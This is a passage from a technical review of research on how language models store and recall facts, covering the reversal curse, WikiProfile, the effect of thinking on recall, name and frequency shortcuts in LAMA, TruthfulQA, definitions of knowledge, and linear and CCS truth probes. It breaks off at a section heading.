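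In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report results that seem at first to show the opposite. They searched for single MLP neurons that respond to one person or place. In an early layer of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found a neuron that responded to Barack Obama, even when his name was misspelled. They reversed its activation and tripled its strength, then measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is the model's recall for an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the neurons they found for 200 well-known subjects, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

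They also replaced the names in questions with "X" and activated the neuron matching each name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron. They tuned the strength of the activation for each subject, so the 63% figure is somewhat inflated. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

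The two studies are compatible if such a neuron identifies the subject and many layers then supply the facts. In that case, a single neuron can control access to all the model's facts about Obama without storing any of them.

### How many facts fit, and in what form

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, measured how many facts a model can store by training small transformers only to memorise. They generated millions of statements from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", hid the answer and trained each network until it stopped improving. At 80% accuracy, a network with 55 million parameters could store 1 million facts and one with 160 million parameters could store 7 million, so each additional fact took about 17 parameters between those sizes.

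Naming one of the 6 million people, places and things in the test takes at most log₂(6,000,000), or about 22.5 bits. The larger network got 80% of 7 million facts right, so it stored at most about 126 million bits, or roughly 0.8 bits per parameter. It stored less than that because many facts share a few common answers, such as the names of countries. But Heinzerling and Inui present their results as lower bounds, since better training might fit more in.

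If capacity keeps growing at the same rate, a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters could hold a large part of Wikidata. But ordinary training doesn't repeat a list of facts until the model can recall them, and Guo and Li argue that much of the capacity is used for grammar and reasoning.

Storing a statement also doesn't guarantee that a network can use it. Heinzerling and Inui prompted their networks for memorised facts in new words, such as "Barack Obama is from" after training on "was born in". The networks handled wordings very close to the original, but for less similar ones they first needed between 5 and 100 training examples of the new wording. Since so few examples can't have supplied millions of missing answers, they must have taught the network to connect a new kind of question with facts it already held.

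### The reversal curse

The order of a sentence can matter as well as its wording. Berglund and colleagues documented a pattern called the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often can't recall A when given B. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

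A person who learns the first fact can usually work out the second, but next-word prediction doesn't directly train a model to do this. Training on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "the Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis" without making "Oasis" more probable after a mention of the Boardwalk. In terms of the three steps, the network learns to add the club to its information about the band, but not to add the band to its information about the club. Researchers have also attributed the failure to details of the training process and to the fact that many statements appear in only one direction.

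### Empty shelves or lost keys?

An ordinary test can't show whether a model that misses the Boardwalk question lacks the fact or fails to reach it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish these cases. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

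| What the model receives | What it has to supply | Questions | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer | Paterson's name | 1 | Encoding |
| The same text, ending in a question | Paterson's name | 1 | Encoding |
| A direct question alone, in two wordings | Paterson's name | 2 | Recall |
| A reverse question alone, in two wordings | The band's name | 2 | Recall |
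| Each of those four questions with four options | The right option | 4 | Recognition |

The encoding tests assume that the model's training data probably included the article, and they put the model in a situation close to that training. If the model can complete the fact there, Calderon and colleagues infer that its weights contain the fact. They didn't allow thinking, because a model might use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored.

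Each model answered every question eight times. A question's grade, $g(q)$, is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. The two definitions are then

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q\in\mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>0.5$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds the two encoding tests for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ holds its four recall questions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either encoding test. It knows the fact only if it passes all four recall questions, in both directions and both wordings.

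These definitions, together with thinking, sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
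| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts in the benchmark, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. Almost no correct answers came from inferring a fact the model hadn't stored, though the benchmark excludes facts that are easy to guess.

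In Google's open Gemma 3 models, increasing size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% but raised recall failures from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored many more facts but could not use all of them.

Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Earlier researchers had mostly taken errors on obscure subjects as a sign that the model lacked the facts.

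Wording, by contrast, made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Heinzerling and Inui's small networks were trained on a single wording of each fact, while a large model's training data often contains the same fact in many wordings, which may be why large models handle rewording better.

### Recognising an answer that the model can't produce

Twelve of the 13 models showed the reversal curse. GPT-5, for instance, answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. But the curse disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both.

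Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall Bobby Paterson from the band's name, which is the direction it learned. It could then pick the right option without having stored a link from Paterson to the band.

Under either explanation, the result is encouraging for closed-book verification. A statement such as "Bobby Paterson formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again" contains both names, so a model judging it can start from whichever name lets it retrieve the fact. It may therefore recognise a true statement that it could not have produced as an answer.

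### How strong is the evidence?

The gap between encoding and knowing is partly a result of the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact but all four to know it, so an occasional mistake counts as a recall failure. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded. Counting only the direct questions, it failed on 17%, so about half of the gap comes from requiring the reverse questions too. The remaining 17% is harder to attribute to the definitions, since the direct questions have the same answers as the encoding tests.

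Those tests measure storage only indirectly. The text before the answer averages 116 words and may contain clues that let a model guess. For example, knowing that a band formed in Manchester around 1990 makes it easier to guess the club where it first played. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess, but they couldn't inspect the weights of the commercial models to confirm that the facts were stored. The tests can also miss a stored fact if the passage doesn't prompt the model to recall it.

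All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. A model may have encoded far fewer facts from local newspapers or company records, and failure to encode those facts could still be the main problem. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of SimpleQA's obscure questions. Some of those errors may have come from facts it had not encoded, and others from facts it had encoded but failed to recall.

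The study's other weaknesses matter less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, but a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. Changing the 0.5 threshold changed the percentages but not the main findings. When Calderon and colleagues raised it to 0.99, the best models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

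Thinking helped models recall facts, even though a question such as where Oasis first played can't be solved in steps like a syllogism or a sum. It helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which shrank the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps models answer correctly. In most of the models that developers had trained to think, thinking also made correct answers more consistent. This counts against the explanation that thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, because extra variety could not make correct answers more consistent. In the smaller Gemma models, which had no such training and only followed an instruction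 to reason first, thinking made correct answers less consistent.

Another explanation is that the model works out the answer from other facts. If so, thinking should also help with facts the model hasn't stored. Thinking helped with 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't directly recall, but with no more than about 20% of those they hadn't stored. That favours the third explanation, that thinking helps the model reach a stored fact. The comparison is imperfect because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

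In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that let the user turn thinking on or off, asking each question up to 100 times. With thinking on, the models gave correct answers that they practically never gave with it off. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation, regardless of what the thinking contained. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy was 26.2% on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, up from 20.6% without thinking, and 55.4% on 1,000 simpler questions about people and places, up from 45.7%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered and not just the change of mode.

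Meaningless text before an answer can help a model recall a fact, because every extra token passes through all the layers and can draw on the activations of the tokens before it, which gives the model more computation before it has to answer. For example, without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year after a long run of meaningless text, but not after a short one. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined, and meaningless text never matched real thinking over many attempts.

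The rest of the improvement came from the content of the thinking. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer from the list and gave the remaining text to the model with thinking turned off. It answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming. Related facts make it easier for the model to recall the answer, much as the opening of a Wikipedia article does in WikiProfile.

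Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the related facts. To check them, the researchers gave each fact separately to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search turned on. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, so false facts probably cause some of the wrong answers.

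*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason don't by default use their thinking to recall facts as well as they could, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve their recall.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do the priming explicitly. The first model is given a question and a few related facts that don't contain the answer, and writes more facts that might connect them. A second model, which stays unchanged during training, tries to answer with this help, and the first model is rewarded if the answer is right. The first model then learns to answer on its own. According to an automatic evaluation, more than 80% of the facts it added were real connecting facts that it couldn't have derived from those it was given.

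This is only indirect evidence about simple recall, since the training questions needed several steps and every prompt included some retrieved facts. On TriviaQA, a set of one-step questions not used in training, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with reasoning from 51.2% to 59.5%. Qwen3-8B, which already had built-in thinking, improved only from 60.1% to 62.3%. On PopQA, whose questions cover many obscure subjects, it hardly improved, from 22.3% to 22.5%.

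## Does a correct verdict come from a stored fact or a general pattern?

A correct verdict doesn't show that a model has stored the fact, because the model may have guessed from a general pattern, such as a surname that suggests a nationality, or worked out the answer from other facts. Guessing explained a good part of BERT's apparent knowledge in 2019. Today's best models have stored far more facts, so they probably guess less often about well-documented subjects.

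### Three routes to one verdict

The statement "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", about the writer of the Pippi Longstocking books, is adapted from an example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024). A model could call it true for any of three reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Route | What the model relies on | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
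| Recall | The stored fact that Lindgren was born in Sweden | Ask about Swedes whose names suggest another country. Guessing from names would fail. |
| Guess | "Lindgren" sounds Swedish | Ask about an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name. A model that guesses will still answer "Sweden". |
| Inference | Lindgren was born in Vimmerby, and Vimmerby is in Sweden | Train a model on those two facts but never on the conclusion, then ask for the conclusion. |

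These tests show more clearly what a model can do than what it did in a particular case. If a model places the invented Karin Lindqvist in Sweden, it has learned to guess from names, but it may still have judged the statement about Lindgren by recalling her birthplace, or by both recalling and guessing.

### Names that give the answer away

The 2019 test by Petroni and colleagues, called LAMA (Language Model Analysis), did not separate recall from guessing. Its largest part had about 34,000 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, such as native language and manufacturer. Each fact became a sentence with a gap, and the model had to rank the right word first among about 21,000. BERT-large did so 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences scored about the same, at 33.8%, so the researchers suggested that language models might one day replace such systems.

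However, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to appear together without understanding the sentences that state the facts.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They compared BERT to a quiz contestant who seems well informed until the second answer. For two other French-speaking actors, Sylvia Lopez and Orane Demazis, BERT answered Spanish and Albanian.

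To measure the effect, the researchers removed the LAMA questions that a model could answer from the subject's name alone. They first removed questions whose answer appears in the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three answers. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

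BERT-base, the smaller version, scored 29.2% on the full set, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. The remaining questions don't seem to have been harder in general, because a version of BERT that received a numerical representation of the person or thing in place of the name scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on the filtered one. But the filters removed every question that BERT could have guessed, including any it had actually recalled, so we can't tell from the drop exactly how many of its answers were guesses.

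### Wording that gives the answer away

A model can also guess from the wording of the question. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that a few answers were correct for a large share of LAMA's questions. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes every answer to a relation equally common, and tested BERT-large on both.

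| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Share covered by BERT's own five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers in WIKI-UNI were much more varied, but BERT kept giving the same few. The distribution of its answers stayed similar when the researchers hid the subject and left only the wording, as in "___ was born in ___". The two distributions had a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

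Other researchers had searched for wordings that raised BERT's score on LAMA, and some of the highest-scoring ones had little to do with the question. On questions about where people worked, "was born in" scored 40.3%, while "used to work in" scored 11.0%. Cao and colleagues concluded that the better wordings were the ones that led BERT towards the test's most common answers.

They also tried putting a solved example, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before the question. This helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a place, but did not help it choose the right place.

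BERT's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is still far above the 1.7% from always giving the most common answer. BERT was therefore using something about the subject, though in some cases probably only its name. Its score may also have dropped from LAMA to WIKI-UNI because making all answers equally common brings in more obscure ones, which appeared less often in its training text.

### Words that appear together

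A model can guess from facts about a particular subject as well as from the subject's name. Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but the training text may mention him more often with Chicago than with Hawaii. A model that has learned only which words appear near "Obama" could answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born.

A direct test of this would change how often the words appear together and retrain the model, which takes a lot of computation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, instead estimated the effect from the original training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each subject, they found the two candidate answers that appeared with it most often. They then measured how much more often the model chose the more frequent one, after adjusting for how many times each appeared with the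 subject. They used similar comparisons for two other shortcuts. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Shortcut | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the answer seen most often with the subject | 18.5 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Giving the answer seen most often with the wording | 12.4 | 9.3 | 16.6 |
| Repeating the answer from an identical training sentence | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

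The word seen most often with a subject is frequently the right answer, so the researchers included sentences that changed the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___", which a model completed with "France". A model that always answered correctly would have shown an effect of only 0.2 points for the first shortcut, and untrained networks showed almost none.

The effects vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. In 25 retrained copies of BERT, the first shortcut's effect was more than 57 points for manufacturers and capitals, but less than 2 for birthplaces and almost none for occupations.

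All these estimates assume that Elazar and colleagues accounted for everything that affects both the training text and the model's answers. Only retraining could confirm this. The method also requires the training text, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis on those models.

### Separating recall from guesswork

Studies of how networks recall facts usually began with statements that a model completed correctly, and assumed that it had recalled the facts. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, taken from a dataset by Meng and colleagues. They judged that the model had probably used a shortcut for 510 of them. Another check found 365 statements about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the facts.

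They then built cleaner sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by asking three questions about each completion.

1. Is it the right kind of answer? After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", "Sweden" is a fact, but "the" only continues the sentence.
2. Is the answer stable? It had to be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. Otherwise they classed it as guesswork.
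3. Could a shortcut explain it? They checked for words shared between the subject and the answer, for suggestive names and for suggestive wording.

The shortcut set used invented people, about whom a model can't have stored any facts. Each fact in the recall set needed a correct and stable answer from the model, no detectable shortcut, and a subject with many Wikipedia page views. Only 191 facts met these conditions for GPT-2 XL, and 580 for Llama 2 7B.

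In causal tracing, MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect on recalled facts, as Meng and colleagues had found. For shortcuts and guesses, later MLPs at the last word before the answer mattered more. This suggests that recalling a fact and guessing it are different computations, at least in these models. Part of the difference could arise because the shortcut set contains only invented names, which a network may process differently from familiar ones.

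Page views would be a poor guide to what a newer model has memorised, since the best ones have encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, even the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues also found very few lucky guesses. When answering without thinking, each of their 13 models knew a fact it hadn't encoded in fewer than 0.5% of cases. But WikiProfile leaves out easily guessed facts, so we can't tell from it how often frontier models guess about easier statements, such as one about Lindgren's country of birth.

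### Facts that no training document states

Models can also reach true conclusions that are not stated in their training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences giving the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. No sentence named the hidden city, but together the distances identified it as Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that no single distance would reveal the answer, and added some noise to the distances.

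The experiment used five hidden cities at once, with about 5,000 examples for each. When asked to name a city without thinking first, the model was right 56% of the time. If it had learned which five cities were involved but not which was which, it would have scored 20%. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the unnamed city, it gave the right option a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

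The model seems to have worked out the cities during training, not when it was asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, again without allowing thinking.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, that followed a hidden rule. The model could then often write out the rule, in this case "divide by 3 and round down", but it did poorly with more complicated rules. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks used to compare the two models, though the researchers still describe the ability as unreliable. These experiments also concentrated thousands of clues in a small dataset. In ordinary training, such clues are scattered among unrelated documents, which could make the inference harder.

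### When a pattern is enough

Whether a model should rely on a general pattern depends on the statement. Here are four true statements and what a model could do if it had never read them.

| Statement | What connects it to other facts | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,241 × 123 = 152,643 | A rule without exceptions | Work it out |
| Platypuses have hair | A rule about mammals | Infer it, if it knows that platypuses are mammals |
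| Daniel Ceccaldi's native language was French | A tendency of names to match languages | Guess, and probably get this one wrong |
| A person's date of birth | Almost nothing | Pick one of 365 days |

A model can only practically multiply by generalising, since no training text could list every product. It has to store each person's birthday, so the bound on errors for facts that appear only once in the training text applies to birthdays.

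The reversal curse also seems to depend on the kind of fact. GPT-3.5 could work backwards from the result of a hidden rule to the starting number, although its training examples only went forwards. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because the rules were simple and it could already invert them. There is no similar rule that the model could invert to get from the Boardwalk club to Oasis.

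The LAMA benchmark includes facts that can be partly guessed from a person's name, such as their birthplace, and facts that are nearly arbitrary, such as their date of birth. BERT-large gave the right birthplace for 16.1% of people, compared with 4.6% for a program that always gave the most common answer. For dates of birth, it scored 1.4%, slightly below the program's 1.9%.

Tendencies are the most awkward case for someone checking statements. Elazar and colleagues point out that an educated guess is reasonable when a model has no stored fact. But a checker that judges people's native languages only by their names, however accurate overall, will approve every false statement that fits the name, such as the claim that Ceccaldi's native language was Italian. Frequency shortcuts in entailment have the same weakness.

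### Learning what people get wrong

A general pattern can also mislead because people repeat the same mistake. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most people who write about broken mirrors mention seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts text well will mention it too.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for popular falsehoods that a model repeats from its training data. It distinguishes them from ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123. A larger model that learns its training data better should make fewer ordinary mistakes but may produce more imitative falsehoods.

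TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I don't know" was acceptable.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94%. In most of the model families, larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that you can't see anything in it, and the largest said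 that you would have seven years of bad luck.

GPT-3's low score is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They tested many of them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 after seeing where it failed. Better evidence for their explanation is that larger models did worse on these questions but better on questions with the same form that didn't involve a misconception.

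That trend appeared in models trained mainly to predict text. Developers now also train chatbots to give answers that people or automatic graders judge to be good, which can make them less likely to repeat popular falsehoods. It is unclear how well the frontier models of late 2026 do on TruthfulQA. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.

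In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked more recent models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to rate the scientific credibility of only three statements, from 0 to 100. All the models gave average scores of 95 to 100 to a basic point of evolutionary theory, and 0 to 5 to the long-refuted idea that organisms directly pass on traits they acquire during life.

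The models disagreed about the third statement, which began with accepted ideas about how evolution favours helping relatives and extended them to unsupported claims about ethnic groups and migration. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15, GPT-5.1 gave it about 36, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75. Three months later, Grok 4.1 Fast still gave it 75 through its API, but gave it 0 in 13 of 15 attempts on the website.

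A missing fact is unlikely to explain such a difference between two versions of the same service. Scarso and colleagues attribute the difference to settings that the company controls and users can't see. The middling scores are harder to interpret, because a statement that combines sound premises with an unsupported conclusion has no obviously correct rating. Still, the results suggest that current models find it harder to judge a false claim when it comes with true ones than when scientists have plainly rejected it.

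### Does a correct guess count as knowledge?

A model might guess correctly from Lindgren's surname that she was born in Sweden. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. The last column of the table shows whether this guess counts as knowledge under each one.

| What knowledge requires | How it might apply to a model | Would the guess count? |
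|---|---|---|
| A true belief that fits with the rest of what one believes | High confidence in the statement and everything that follows from it, with no contradictions | Possibly, if the model is confident and consistent |
| A true belief with a justification | High confidence, plus a rationale or a source in the training data | Only if a surname is a good enough reason |
| A true belief reached by aiming at the truth, not by luck | A process directed only at truth | Probably not |
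| A belief that leads to other correct and relevant predictions | Mostly correct answers to related questions | Perhaps, since Lindgren's language is also guessable |
| Nothing more basic, because knowledge can't be broken down into parts | A separate store of known facts inside the model | No, because the model has no stored fact |

The third definition responds to an objection to the second. In the objection, someone sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that a sheep is there. The animal is a dog, but a sheep is hidden behind it. The belief is true and the person has a reason for it, but most philosophers would say this isn't knowledge, because the person was right only by luck.

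Fierro and colleagues tested the open model Llama 3 8B against several of the definitions, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together contradict the statement, so the model fails the first definition. It passes the second because it produced a sound explanation when prompted to reason step by step, and the fourth because the belief usually leads to correct predictions.

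The contradiction may be less serious than it looks. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and few would conclude that those people don't know what a platypus is. Many people would therefore fail to meet the first definition too.

The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition of knowledge that excludes luck was the most popular among philosophers. Of the philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. Most computer scientists also accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief without justification, but about half of the philosophers rejected it. When asked whether the language models of the time knew anything, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes.

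## Do a model's internal activations show what is true?

A small classifier that uses only a model's activations can often separate true from false on simple factual statements, even on topics its training examples didn't cover. Showing that the classifier is detecting truth is harder. Some early classifiers failed when a statement contained the word "not", and later ones still miss many false claims based on familiar associations, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

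### How to train and test a truth probe

A linear probe estimates the probability that a statement is true from a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$, using $p(\text{true})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}+b)$, where $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Most studies record the activations at the last token, often the full stop, because attention lets that token draw on the whole statement. Logistic regression then fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to statements labelled true or false. Researchers call $\mathbf{w}$ a truth direction because the estimated probability rises the further a statement's activations lie along it.

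A difference-of-means probe gets its direction by subtraction alone:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}},\qquad p(\text{true})=\sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{h})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations of the true and false statements. Bertolazzi and colleagues found their direction for logical validity the same way. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer this method because logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, and that direction may be tilted to avoid an unrelated feature. When the new statements resemble the training data, they use $\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{h}$ instead, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how activations vary within each group. This gives less weight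 to directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of truth.

A high score on new statements from the same dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because the probe may have learned the wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the letters and words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any activations. The classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so a probe that does equally well on them might be using only the wording. A better test is to train the probe on one topic or type of sentence and test it on another.

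Separating true statements from false ones could help a language model predict text, even though it isn't trained to label them. A writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, but may follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with a sentence about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared with other true ones, and false with false. The network quickly memorised individual facts, then much more slowly learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. This is one way a truth direction could form in a large model.

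### The first probes

The example about the sun comes from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* by Azaria and Mitchell (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network, which they tested on each topic after training it on the other five. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model had read less about elements.

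When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was right only about 54% of the time. Its activations therefore seemed to contain much more information about truth than its answers did. But OPT was a weak model and bad at this kind of request, so the comparison overstates the probe's advantage. The probe was also less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written. It got 64% right at the best layer, or 71% after the researchers raised the cutoff for "true". GPT-4 got 84% of the same sentences right when they asked it directly.

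Both kinds of probe described so far need labels, and people can label a statement as true or false only if they know which it is. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" ($x^+$) and one answering "no" ($x^-$).
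2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no", so that the probe can't just detect which word is at the end.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, while minimising the sum of two penalties:

$$L=\underbrace{\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

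The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so a second penalty is added that is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The second penalty alone would not prevent a probe from assigning zero to both texts, which would mean both are false. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5 and 1 for two probabilities of zero.

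Over five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less affected when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. Such prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The misleading prompts mostly did not affect the other models, so the test shows little about them.

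Neither penalty measures whether an answer is true. Suppose each text includes an expert's opinion on the question. "The expert agrees with this answer" is true of exactly one text in each pair, so a probe that detected agreement could reduce both penalties to zero even if the expert were usually wrong. Farquhar and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that it often was on their datasets, but finding that out required the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

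### The word "not"

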